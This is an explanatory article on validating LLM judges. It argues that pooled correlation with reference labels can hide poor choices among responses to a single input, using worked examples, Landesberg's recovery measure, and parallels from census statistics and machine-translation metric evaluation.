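# Why LLM judges that agree with people across a dataset still pick the wrong response to a single input

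## What an LLM judge does and how it is checked against people

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to score or compare the responses of other language models. Developers want such judges because many requests to chatbots have no single correct answer for a program to check. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how closely a text resembles a reference text, which works badly for a travel blog or an apology to a customer, and human ratings are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 and other strong models of the time could replace human raters. Its name for the approach, "LLM-as-a-judge", is still used.

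An LLM judge needs at least an input and a response to it. The input is the prompt or instruction, with any conversation before it. The judge's own prompt adds the criteria and sometimes a correct answer for comparison. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) adopts a scheme from an earlier survey in which the judge returns a score, a ranking or a label, often with an explanation or suggestions for improvement.

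### The three judging formats

Suppose an online shop gives a model this instruction: "Tell the customer in fewer than 30 words that the parcel is late. Apologize, and do not give a new delivery date." Response A reads: "Sorry, your parcel is running late. We'll write again as soon as it is on its way." Response B reads: "Thank you so much for your patience! We sincerely apologize that your parcel has been delayed, and we're delighted to confirm that it will reach you this Thursday." B is warmer, but it gives a new delivery date, which the instruction prohibited.

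In pointwise judging, the judge scores each response on its own. Zheng and colleagues' prompt for this has the judge write a short explanation and then give a rating from 1 to 10, considering qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. The shop would make separate calls for A and B, each containing only one of the replies. Both might get an 8. Zheng and colleagues warned that separate scores may miss subtle differences between two particular responses.

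Pairwise judging puts both replies in one prompt and asks which is better, usually with a tie allowed. The order of the replies matters, because many judges lean toward whichever comes first, so a careful user runs each comparison twice with the order swapped and counts a win only if both runs agree. That costs more. Four replies need four pointwise calls, but they form six pairs, which makes twelve calls with the swap. Sorting the replies with fewer comparisons is risky, since, as *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out, pairwise verdicts can run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. (There is also a listwise format, with all the replies in one prompt, which makes the task harder and the effect of order stronger.)

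Constraint-by-constraint judging splits an instruction into constraints, each of which is a single checkable requirement. The shop's instruction has four: report the delay, apologize, stay under 30 words, and give no new date. Each constraint that a response fails to meet is a violation. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) prints a typical prompt for this format. The judge receives the conversation and one requirement, writes an explanation, and returns true or false. Each requirement gets its own call. The separate calls seem to be worth the money, because *RubricEval* (2026), a test of judges on this kind of verdict, found that judging one requirement at a time worked better than judging the whole checklist at once.

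The simplest rule for combining the judge's answers, which *Prosa* (2026) traces to a benchmark named InFoBench, is to take the share of requirements met, so A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.75. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulized industries, has a stricter rule under which a response fails if it misses any requirement, however minor. B loses a quarter of its score for promising Thursday under the first rule and all of it under the second, although the judge's individual answers are identical.

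A person can do any of these tasks too, and the statistical model in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relies on this. In the pointwise case, a human and a judge each rate the same input and response. In the pairwise case, each reads the same input and two responses, A and B, and decides whether A wins, B wins, or they tie. Every check of a judge against people compares the human's verdicts with the judge's on the same items.

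### What people use the verdicts for

Chehbouni and colleagues list three broad functions for judges: evaluating models, improving models, and labeling or generating data. Here it is more useful to ask what the judge has to get right.

To find out which of two models is better, a developer runs both on several hundred inputs and averages the judge's scores for each model. Ordering the models by these averages gives a system ranking. Individual mistakes have little effect on the ranking as long as they don't favor one model. If the judge wrongly prefers B for the late parcel and makes the opposite mistake on the next input, the averages barely change.

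The shop, by contrast, might generate several replies to the same customer and send the one the judge ranks highest. This is called best-of-n, where n is the number of replies. The judge's average accuracy across customers doesn't help the one who gets the wrong reply. Reranking, which orders a set of candidate responses before anyone uses them, also requires the judge to be right on each input. Both are forms of within-input selection, which means choosing the best of several responses to the same input.

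In principle, training with a judge's scores as the reward also depends on score differences between responses to the same input, because the training algorithm strengthens the responses that scored higher than others to that input. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) makes this inference but reports experiments only on selection, so the claim about training rests on reasoning about how the method works.

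The same judging format can serve uses that require different abilities. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) names both automatic model evaluation and learning from AI feedback as applications of pairwise judging, and a judge could be good enough for one but not the other.

### The measures of agreement

To test a judge, researchers need reference labels, which are the scores or preferences they treat as correct. The labels may come from people, a program or a stronger model.

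Percent agreement is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the reference label. It is easy to understand, but it can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose people find violations in 10 of 100 replies. A judge that passes every reply agrees with them on 90 replies but misses all 10 violations.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

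Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters kept the same proportion of each verdict but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. For the judge that passes everything, $P_o$ and $P_e$ are both 90%, so kappa is 0. The correction is usually smaller. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark that uses a judge to detect undesirable behavior in chatbots, agreement between the judge and annotators was 86.7%, with a kappa of 0.71. Pairs of human annotators reached 88.9% and 0.76.

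F1 for one class is the measure to look at when the interesting cases are rare. It combines precision (of the replies the judge flagged, how many really had a violation) with recall (of the replies with a violation, how many the judge flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A second judge might flag 8 of the 100 replies, 4 of them correctly. Its precision would be 0.5, its recall 0.4, and its F1 for violations 0.44. Its percent agreement would be 90%, the same as for the judge that flagged nothing.

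Scores on a scale need other measures. Pearson correlation ($r$) runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is high when the judge's scores rise above and fall below their average in proportion to people's scores. A constant offset between the two sets doesn't affect it. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical case of a judge that always scores 0.3 points lower than people do. Its correlation could be 0.95 while its kappa is only 0.45, because the scores move together but seldom match. Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation calculated on ranks instead of raw scores.

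Kendall's tau measures only agreement in order. It is the number of pairs of items that the judge and the reference labels put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A variant, tau-b, adjusts for ties. Four replies make six pairs. If the judge reverses only one pair, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, which seems to show good agreement. But if that pair is the top two replies, best-of-n sends the wrong one.

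### How researchers usually validate a judge

Early studies had a judge score texts from benchmarks that already included human scores, then reported the correlation between the two. Chehbouni and colleagues describe how this became the main test of a judge, even though the human scores were often of doubtful quality. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) finds that software engineering research similarly merges the human ratings of each item into one label, then reports one coefficient for the entire benchmark. Such a figure measures dataset-level agreement, which is how well the judge and the reference labels match over all inputs and responses pooled together. A typical example is *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in AI agents, which reports that its judge matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 answers and takes this as evidence of reliable alignment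 with human judgment.

The best-known figure comes from a 2023 study in which Zheng and colleagues had six models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. They collected about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better from 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. After excluding ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers, first-turn agreement was 85%, compared with 81% between people and 50% for random verdicts. The 85% is based on 859 of 1,343 votes. With all the votes included, agreement was 66%, compared with 63% between people and 33% for random verdicts.

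MT-Bench comes closer to within-input selection than most validations do, since each vote compares two answers to one question. But the six models that wrote the answers ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training as an assistant, so many of the comparisons must have been easy. When Zheng and colleagues split the results by pair of models, agreement ran from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. In a separate test, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked GPT-4 to compare the two answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. These pairs were hard, and people could not always tell the answers apart either, but best-of-n with a single model produces the same kind of pair.

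High agreement with people on one task doesn't guarantee high agreement on another. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on 20 datasets with human labels. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on the ordinary items of an instruction-following test but below zero on safety ratings of conversations. Agreement can depend as much on which people are chosen as on the task. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with the ratings of two panels. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers, depending on which quality was rated.

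A judge can appear to match or beat human raters because of how the two are scored. Studies often score the judge against the median of several human ratings but score people against each other. The median is an easier target than any one person's ratings because it smooths out individual quirks. When He and colleagues instead compared each human rater with the median of the remaining raters, the best published judges fell below the human baseline overall on three software engineering benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement.

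*Judge's Verdict* is a more demanding validation than most. Han and colleagues tested 54 models as judges of 1,994 answers from six question-answering datasets, which range from reading comprehension to corporate documents. Three experts had rated every answer as wrong, partly right or right. Thirty-six judges reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average rating. A second test used kappa to compare each remaining judge's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with one another, which averaged 0.801. Of the 36 judges, 27 passed, with 23 scoring within one standard deviation of that figure and 4 scoring above that range. One of the nine that failed was gpt-5-chat, which had a correlation of 0.809 and a kappa of 0.720.

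The second test is an improvement because it catches judges that are consistently too harsh or too lenient, but it still tests them on a pool of answers. Four models wrote the answers, sometimes with no documents, sometimes with retrieved documents and sometimes with the reference documents for the question. The pool probably contains many plain failures alongside complete answers, and the judges were given the correct answer. Han and colleagues do not report how often a judge put two answers to the same question in the right order.

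Suppose the shop picks one of the 27 judges and asks it to choose between A and B. The shop cannot infer from a correlation of 0.86 over nearly two thousand answers whether the judge will notice the promise of Thursday despite the friendly tone, or how often it would choose correctly over a thousand such pairs. Landesberg measured the ability to choose between responses to the same input directly, using the correlation inside each input and recovery, the share of the possible gain from selection that a judge achieves. Landesberg found a judge that looked acceptable on the pooled correlation but did poorly on both of these measures.

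## How a high correlation can hide wrong choices

The table covers three inputs with two responses each. It lists each response's reference label and its scores from two imaginary judges, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Input | Reference labels | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.9 |

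Judge 1 prefers the worse response for every input. Its scores still have a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the labels, because both the scores and the labels are low for the two responses to the first input and high for the two responses to the third. The six responses make 15 pairs. Judge 1 correctly orders all 12 pairs whose responses belong to different inputs. It misorders only the three pairs that share an input, but those are the only pairs that matter in best-of-n.

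Judge 2 picks the better response every time, but it overrates both responses to the second input, which lowers its pooled correlation to 0.87. Anyone choosing between the two judges by pooled correlation would therefore choose the other one, which always picks the worse response.

Real judges are not this extreme, but the same arithmetic shows how much of their reported correlation reflects an ability to pick the better response to a single input.

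### Input averages and deviations

Landesberg splits every score into the average for its input and a deviation from that average:

$$S_{x,i} = \mu^S_x + \varepsilon^S_{x,i} \qquad\qquad O_{x,i} = \mu^O_x + \varepsilon^O_{x,i}$$

Here $S_{x,i}$ is the judge's score for response $i$ to input $x$, and $O_{x,i}$ is the reference label for the same response. The average reflects whatever affects all the responses to an input. If a customer asks where a parcel is and the shop has no tracking data, every reply will disappoint. If the customer asks for the opening hours, nearly every reply will be fine. A judge can give low scores to the first set of replies and high scores to the second without being able to tell a good reply from a slightly better one.

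The deviations for each input add up to zero. In the covariance of $S$ and $O$, the terms that multiply one side's average by the other side's deviation therefore cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,O) = \mathrm{Cov}(\mu^S,\mu^O) + \mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon^S,\varepsilon^O)$$

The variances split in the same way. Let $B_S$ be the share of the variance in the judge's scores that lies between inputs, $\mathrm{Var}(\mu^S)/\mathrm{Var}(S)$, and let $B_O$ be the same share for the labels. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the pooled correlation:

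$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B_S B_O} \; + \; r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B_S)(1-B_O)}$$

The first correlation, $r_{\text{between}}$, compares the judge's average for each input with the labels' average for that input. The second, the within-input correlation $r_{\text{within}}$, compares the deviations from these averages. For Judge 1, both variance shares are 0.96, $r_{\text{between}}$ is 1 and $r_{\text{within}}$ is −1, so $r$ = 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92.

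The two square roots depend heavily on which inputs and responses the tester collected. If the requests in a dataset range from trivial to impossible, and the responses to each request are similar, the within-input correlation gets almost no weight. More generally, Landesberg states that for any pooled correlation between 0 and 1, and any two levels of recovery from 0% to 100%, there are two datasets with that correlation, one with each level of recovery. Recovery therefore can't be calculated from the pooled correlation alone.

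Selection ignores the input average altogether. Suppose a judge adds an amount $c_x$ to its score for every response to input $x$. In best-of-n, the response with the highest score stays the same:

$$\arg\max_i \,(S_{x,i} + c_x) = \arg\max_i \, S_{x,i}$$

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning two scores into the probability that one response beats the other, uses only the difference between the scores, so the amount cancels there too:

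$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[(S_{x,i}+c_x)-(S_{x,j}+c_x)]}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_{x,i}-S_{x,j})}}$$

In group-relative reinforcement learning, whose best-known algorithm is GRPO, the reward signal is a response's distance from the mean score for its input, usually divided by the standard deviation of the scores for that input. Adding $c_x$ raises the mean by $c_x$ and leaves the standard deviation alone:

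$$A_{x,i} = \frac{(S_{x,i}+c_x)-(\bar{S}_x+c_x)}{\mathrm{sd}(S_x)} = \frac{S_{x,i}-\bar{S}_x}{\mathrm{sd}(S_x)}$$

Predicting which inputs will get good responses, however accurately, therefore doesn't improve any of these decisions, but it does help with others. If the shop sends any reply that scores at least 7 and forwards the rest to an employee, the judge has to recognize when no available reply will satisfy a customer. Pooled correlation appropriately reflects that ability when the judge is used this way.

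### Measuring the choice itself

The within-input correlation describes how much the judge knows about the differences between responses to one input. Recovery and top-1 accuracy measure what the judge achieves with that knowledge. Recovery compares three averages over all inputs, namely the label of the judge's pick, the label of a random pick and the label of the best response:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\bar{O}_{\text{judge}} - \bar{O}_{\text{random}}}{\bar{O}_{\text{best}} - \bar{O}_{\text{random}}}$$

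Recovery is 0% for a judge that does as well as random choice, 100% for a perfect judge, and negative for a judge that does worse than random. Judge 1's picks average 0.50, while random choice would average 0.55 and perfect choice 0.60, so its recovery is −100%.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of inputs on which the judge picks the response with the best label, with ties broken at random. Unlike recovery, it treats all misses alike. In one of Landesberg's examples, the four responses to an input have labels of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.74, so a judge that chooses the second-best response does worse than chance, with a recovery of −27% on that input. If the labels were instead 0.90, 0.89, 0.30 and 0.20, the same mistake would lower the label by only 0.01 and recovery would be 97%, but top-1 accuracy would still be zero.

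In an idealized case, recovery equals the within-input correlation. Landesberg assumes that the labels for each input follow a normal distribution, that the judge's score is the label multiplied by a correlation $\rho$ plus independent noise, and that no scores tie. If scores and labels are both measured in standard deviations from the mean, a response with score $s$ has an expected label of $\rho s$. The judge picks the response with the highest score. Because scores and labels follow the same distribution, that score is on average as far above the mean as the highest label is. The pick's expected label is therefore $\rho$ times that of the best response, so recovery is $\rho$ however many responses there are. Real scores break all three assumptions to some degree, but the within-input correlation, unlike the pooled correlation, is still a reasonable first guess at recovery.

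### Landesberg's measurements

Landesberg used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, with five responses to each prompt. Two responses were from Llama 3.3 70B under the same system prompt, one was from that model under a different system prompt, one was from the larger Llama 405B, and one was deliberately bad. The main test left out the bad one and had the judge choose among the other four. The judge, which the paper identifies as GPT-5, scored each response from 0 to 100 without giving an explanation.

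The pooled correlation was 0.47, which Landesberg considers the kind of figure that leads teams to assume a judge is safe to use. But the within-input correlation was 0.27. Recovery was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). Top-1 accuracy was 31.6%, compared with 25% for random choice among four responses.

Differences between inputs accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The formula above therefore gives the within-input correlation a weight of $\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}$, or 0.22. The within-input correlation is 0.27, so it contributes only 0.06 to the overall correlation of 0.47. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which inputs got good responses and which got bad ones.

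The same formula shows that we could have learned little from the pooled correlation about how well a judge compares responses to the same input. With the variance shares and the between-input correlation held fixed, the pooled correlation would have been 0.63 for a judge whose deviations matched the labels perfectly, 0.41 for one whose deviations were unrelated to the labels, and still 0.19 for one whose deviations were exactly opposite to the labels, like Judge 1's.

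Recovery also fell short of the 27% that the idealized case predicts. Landesberg attributes this partly to tied scores. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores, and its scores barely changed with differences within an input. When a label was 10 points above the average for its input, the judge's score was typically only about 1.8 points above.

#### Easy pairs

When Landesberg put the deliberately bad responses back in, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at evaluating the four ordinary responses. But recovery also rose, from 21.0% to 67.2%, as did the share of untied pairs that the judge ordered correctly, from 67.6% to 88.2%. That share was 98.2% for pairs of one ordinary and one bad response.

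A terrible response differs so much from the others for the same input that a judge can get a high within-input correlation just by spotting it. Subtracting input averages therefore does not fix this problem, which is different from the one in the worked example. Someone who tests a judge on one good answer and three absurd ones will get excellent figures on every measure but learn little about how it chooses among four decent drafts. The test responses have to resemble the ones the judge will compare in use. MT-Bench had the same weakness because it mixed strong and weak models.

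#### Five judges

Landesberg also ran five other judges on a shared sample of 500 inputs.

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-input correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Every judge's pooled correlation is higher than its within-input correlation. Recovery stays within about six percentage points of the within-input correlation in all five rows, which is close to what the idealized case predicts. The best judge here is far better than the one in the main test, so 21% recovery is not the limit for LLM judges.

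Pooled correlation does rank the table's five judges in the same order as recovery, while within-input correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. A developer choosing among these five judges, all scored on the same data, could have relied on the pooled figure. But the developer would have been wrong to conclude from Claude Sonnet 4's pooled correlation of 0.59 that it finds most of the available improvement.

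Rescaling a judge's scores can raise the pooled correlation without improving its selections. Landesberg fitted each judge's scores to the labels with an increasing curve, a common way to correct a judge that is too harsh or too generous in some part of its range. On average, the pooled correlation rose by about 23% and recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. An increasing curve can't move one response above another that the judge had scored higher, so the selections stay the same except where scores tie. When the correction also took response length into account, which allows reordering, the pooled correlation rose by 38% and recovery by 2.6 points, but the judge ordered fewer of the untied pairs correctly. Landesberg attributes this to length breaking many ties without being a good guide to quality.

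#### Mathematics and other data

The labels in a test on 512 mathematics problems leave less room for taste than labels for open-ended questions, because each of the 32 answers to a problem was either correct or incorrect. Differences between inputs accounted for only 30% of the variance in these labels, compared with 81% in the main test. As the formula predicts, the pooled correlation was less misleading than in the main test, at 0.38 compared with 0.30 within inputs. Recovery was 30%.

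The gap between the two correlations shrank, but the judge still chose badly. The split into averages and deviations explains how a pooled correlation can hide a judge's weakness at comparing responses to one input, but not what causes that weakness.

Results on other data vary a lot. On 300 inputs from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that score responses, the within-input correlation was 0.63 and recovery was 86.7% with four responses. On 300 inputs from HelpSteer2, a collection of responses with human ratings, the correlation was 0.62 and recovery was 49.5% with two responses. Both figures were much lower in a small trial that came closest to ordinary best-of-n. In that trial, one model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote four responses to each of 24 inputs, GPT-4.1-mini judged them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the labels. The pooled correlation was 0.70, but the within-input correlation was 0.29 and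 recovery was 2.2%. With only 24 inputs, the recovery figure could easily have been quite different, so it is little more than a reason to run a larger trial.

A low recovery also doesn't mean that selection is pointless. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, two fairly small judges, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, selected among 4 to 40 responses per question, and a larger model graded the selected ones. The selected responses scored on average 7.8 points higher than a single response when the judges had 4 to choose from, and 17.2 points higher when they had 40. In the idealized case, the gain should grow in proportion to the expected maximum of $n$ normal draws, which is 1.03 standard deviations for 4 draws and 2.16 for 40. That is slightly more than double, and so is the measured increase. A mediocre judge captures a fraction of the available gain, and generating more responses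 makes the available gain larger. (The grader, GPT-OSS-120B, belongs to the same family as one of the judges, which may flatter the result.)

### Where the reference labels came from

Landesberg's study is a single-author preprint, and it is unclear whether its main labels came from people. The labels are scores that were stored with every response in the dataset, and Landesberg used them unchanged. The paper doesn't describe them as human votes, but a remark in the appendix that the gap is "not specific to human labels" seems to imply that they were.

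They probably were not. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) appears to use the same data, with 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts (4,961 after filtering) and the same five kinds of response. The purpose was to correct the scores of a cheap judge, GPT-4.1-nano, so that it could compare whole systems. The reference labels were scores from the August 7, 2025 version of GPT-5.

If the 2026 study inherited those labels, then its recovery of 21.0% measures how well a judge reproduces GPT-5's choices, and nobody knows how often people would have agreed with the judge or GPT-5. The study also names the same version of GPT-5 as its judge, so a correlation of 0.47 would be oddly low for a model compared with its own scores, particularly when GPT-5.2 reaches 0.87. Some difference would be normal because Landesberg and Narayan ran GPT-5 with random variation in its output. They explain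 that temperature 0, the setting that minimizes this variation, was not available for that model. Yet the 2026 study reports using GPT-5 at temperature 0. It also reports a recovery of 79.8% for GPT-5 in a separate trial on 40 inputs, in which the model scored responses one at a time.

One possible explanation is that the main scores came from GPT-4.1-nano, the judge in the earlier study. When Landesberg tested that model against labels from GPT-5.2, it had a pooled correlation of 0.49 and a within-input correlation of 0.29, almost the same as the 0.47 and 0.27 in the main test. But its recovery was only 2%, which fits this explanation less well. This is a guess, and the two papers neither confirm it nor rule it out.

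The headline figures are therefore poor evidence about GPT-5 and weak evidence about agreement with people. GPT-5.2 may lead the other four judges partly because it resembles the model that probably wrote the labels. This problem does not affect the decomposition, which is arithmetic and holds for any set of labels, or the mathematics test, whose labels record whether an answer is correct.

### Census regions and machine translation

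Statisticians knew about this problem long before language models existed. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist Robinson compared correlations across regions with correlations across individuals, using the 1930 United States census. Across the country's nine census divisions, the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate had a correlation of 0.946. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203. Immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country (a correlation of 0.118), but divisions with more immigrants had less illiteracy (−0.619), presumably because immigrants had settled mostly in regions where literacy was high.

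Robinson published an equation that links the correlation between groups, the average correlation within groups and the correlation over all individuals. Rearranged, it is the formula given above, with census divisions in place of inputs. Robinson's colleagues had data only on regions and drew conclusions about people. The mistake in validating a judge is slightly different, because the person doing it usually has all the individual scores and could calculate the within-input correlation, but reports a figure that mixes it with the correlation between inputs.

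Machine translation offers a closer parallel. People rate several systems' translations of the same source texts, and researchers check how well an automatic metric matches the ratings. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) defines three ways to calculate this match for individual translations. "No grouping" calculates one correlation across all the translations. "Group by system" calculates a correlation among each system's translations and averages the results. "Group by item" does the same among the translations of each source segment, usually a sentence, so it corresponds to choosing among responses to a single input.

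The annual competition for such metrics at WMT, the main conference in the field, has switched between these methods. In the early years, annotators ranked up to five translations of the same sentence, so the organizers could compare a metric with people only within a sentence. Later, annotators scored each translation separately, so the organizers could also compare translations of different sentences. In 2021 the organizers pooled everything, arguing that the other methods give only a partial view. They used all three methods in 2022 and returned to pooling in 2023.

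Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, tested these methods with metrics that lacked information needed to judge a translation. They trained a language model on past human ratings to predict a translation's quality from the source text alone. They called this a sentinel metric, because a sound test should rank it last. They trained two more, one that saw only a human reference translation and one that saw only the translation being evaluated.

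On the 2023 Chinese-to-English data, the source-only metric ranked fourth by pooled Pearson correlation, counting statistically tied metrics as one place. It ranked above COMET and BLEURT-20, two widely used metrics that do read the translation. It did well because human ratings are lower for sentences that are hard to translate, and it had learned to recognize those sentences. When the correlation was computed separately for each segment, the metric inevitably ranked last, because it gives every translation of a sentence the same score.

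The LLM judge in that comparison, GEMBA-MQM, moved in the opposite direction. It prompts GPT-4 to find translation errors, and it ranked seventh in the pooled ranking, below all three sentinels, but joint first when Perrella and colleagues grouped by segment. They suspect that GPT-4 did poorly in the pooled ranking because it wasn't trained on the human ratings and so hadn't learned their regularities. Pooling can therefore underrate an LLM judge as well as overrate it. The result depends on whether the judge's average scores for each input agree with the labels more closely than its deviations from those averages do, and on what the competing metrics have learned.

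*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) found the same weakness in the English-to-German data from 2024. The source-only sentinel, a metric that does not use the translation, ranked 13th of 26. Its pooled correlation was 0.262, more than half the winner's 0.459, although its correlation within segments was exactly zero.

They proposed taking the differences in score between every two translations of the same source, along with the corresponding differences in human ratings, and calculating one correlation over all of them. When every input has the same number of responses, the result is identical to Landesberg's within-input correlation, because the pairwise differences for an input contain the same information as its deviations from the average. Both measures differ from "group by item", which averages a separate correlation for each segment. Those correlations are erratic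 when there are few translations per segment. DiIanni and Deutsch give the example of a segment whose translations are all perfect except one, which has a trivial error. That error becomes an extreme outlier in the segment's correlation, and the segment counts as much in the average as one with serious mistakes.

They also tested the cancellation argument with an experiment. For each segment, they added the same random amount to the human ratings of all its translations, then recalculated four measures of agreement. Only the pooled Pearson correlation changed.

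Some evidence favors pooled correlation. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, compared 12 ways of calculating a correlation, using 32 metrics and six datasets that covered translation, summaries, stories and dialogue. The pooled Pearson correlation was the best at detecting differences between metrics. It also gave the most stable rankings when they randomly split the inputs into halves and ranked the metrics on each half, which is an advantage for someone with a small test set.

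But a ranking can be the same in both halves of the data and still place a metric high for the wrong ability, such as scoring hard sentences differently from easy ones. Gao and colleagues themselves leave out the correlation between the inputs' average scores because, they say, it may reflect only how difficult the inputs are and "has no significance in evaluation". In Landesberg's main test, that correlation accounts for 0.41 of the 0.47.

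## Why system rankings can be right when single verdicts are wrong

A judge's ability to tell hard inputs from easy ones doesn't help it rank systems either, as long as all the systems answer the same inputs. Like best-of-n, ranking systems therefore depends on comparing responses to the same input, which judges often get wrong. The ranking can still be right because it combines hundreds of comparisons, and some of the mistakes cancel out.

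### How averaging cancels mistakes

Suppose people prefer system A's response to system B's on 60% of inputs. The judge reproduces each preference with probability 0.65, whichever system people prefer. It therefore picks A on 65% of the inputs where people prefer A, and on 35% of the inputs where they prefer B:

$$0.60 \times 0.65 + 0.40 \times 0.35 = 0.53$$

More generally, if $w$ is A's true win rate and $a$ is the judge's accuracy, the measured win rate is

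$$0.5 + (2a - 1)(w - 0.5)$$

Random mistakes lower A's win rate, here from 60% to 53%, but they can't push it below 50% as long as the judge is right more than half the time. With enough inputs, it's possible to distinguish a 53% win rate from 50%.

Ranking two systems reliably takes many comparisons, though. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, calculated how many untied comparisons a developer needs for an 80% chance of detecting the better system at the 5% significance level. The developer needs 153 if the better system wins 60% of them and 617 if it wins 55%. If the judge's mistakes lower a 60% win rate to 53%, the same calculation gives about 1,700, which is about eleven times as many as with perfect verdicts. Developers can often accept that because LLM verdicts are cheap.

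The judge is still wrong on 35% of the inputs, however many there are. If the online shop uses it to choose between two replies to each customer, more than a third of customers get the worse reply.

### When the mistakes favor one system

Now suppose the judge also favors B's style, which shifts five percentage points of the win rate from A to B. A's measured win rate falls to 48%, so B ranks first even though people prefer A. The table gives the chance that the judge ranks A above B.

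| Inputs | Random mistakes only | With a five-point lean toward B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73% | 34% |
| 500 | 91% | 19% |
| 2,000 | 99.6% | 4% |

If the judge leans toward B, more data only makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. The developer would hardly notice the problem from the judge's rate of agreement with people, which falls only from 65% to 63% if the lean changes a random selection of A verdicts to B.

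What matters for a ranking, then, is whether the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes about every system. Suppose each response is either good or bad, and a share $b$ of a system's responses are good. The judge recognizes a good response with probability $p$ and a bad one with probability $q$. The share of responses that it calls good is

$$pb + (1-q)(1-b) = (1-q) + (p+q-1)\,b$$

If $p$ and $q$ are the same for all systems and add up to more than 1, this share rises with $b$, and the judge will rank the systems correctly given enough data. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for scores with two levels, but finds that with three or more, a judge that behaves consistently across systems can still rank them wrongly. For example, suppose a judge scores responses on a scale of 0, 1 and 2, and is accurate except that it gives 0 to every response that deserves 1. System X's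 responses all deserve 1, so its true average is 1. System Y's responses deserve 2 on 45% of inputs and 0 on the rest, so its true average is 0.9. The judge gives X an average of 0 and Y an average of 0.9, so it ranks Y above X even though it applies the same rule to both.

#### How much bias an agreement rate allows

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how misleading a good agreement rate can be. They define judge bias as a system's measured score minus its true score. In the notation above, that is

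$$\text{bias} = (1-q)(1-b) - (1-p)\,b$$

The first term counts bad responses that the judge accepts, and the second counts good responses that it rejects. The agreement rate $r$ depends only on the total number of mistakes, which could all be of one kind. The bias can therefore be as large as $1-r$ in either direction.

A judge that agrees with the reference labels on 85% of each system's responses can still rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose one system has a true score of 60%, and all the judge's mistakes about it are rejections of good responses. Its measured score is 45%. If another system has a true score of 40% and all the mistakes are in its favor, its measured score is 55%. The system that is actually 20 points ahead appears 10 points behind. Without further assumptions, an agreement rate of $r$ guarantees the correct order only when the systems' true scores differ by more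 than $2(1-r)$, which is 30 points here. The best models often differ by a few points at most. Dorner and colleagues conclude that a guarantee for such models would require agreement above 99% on each of them.

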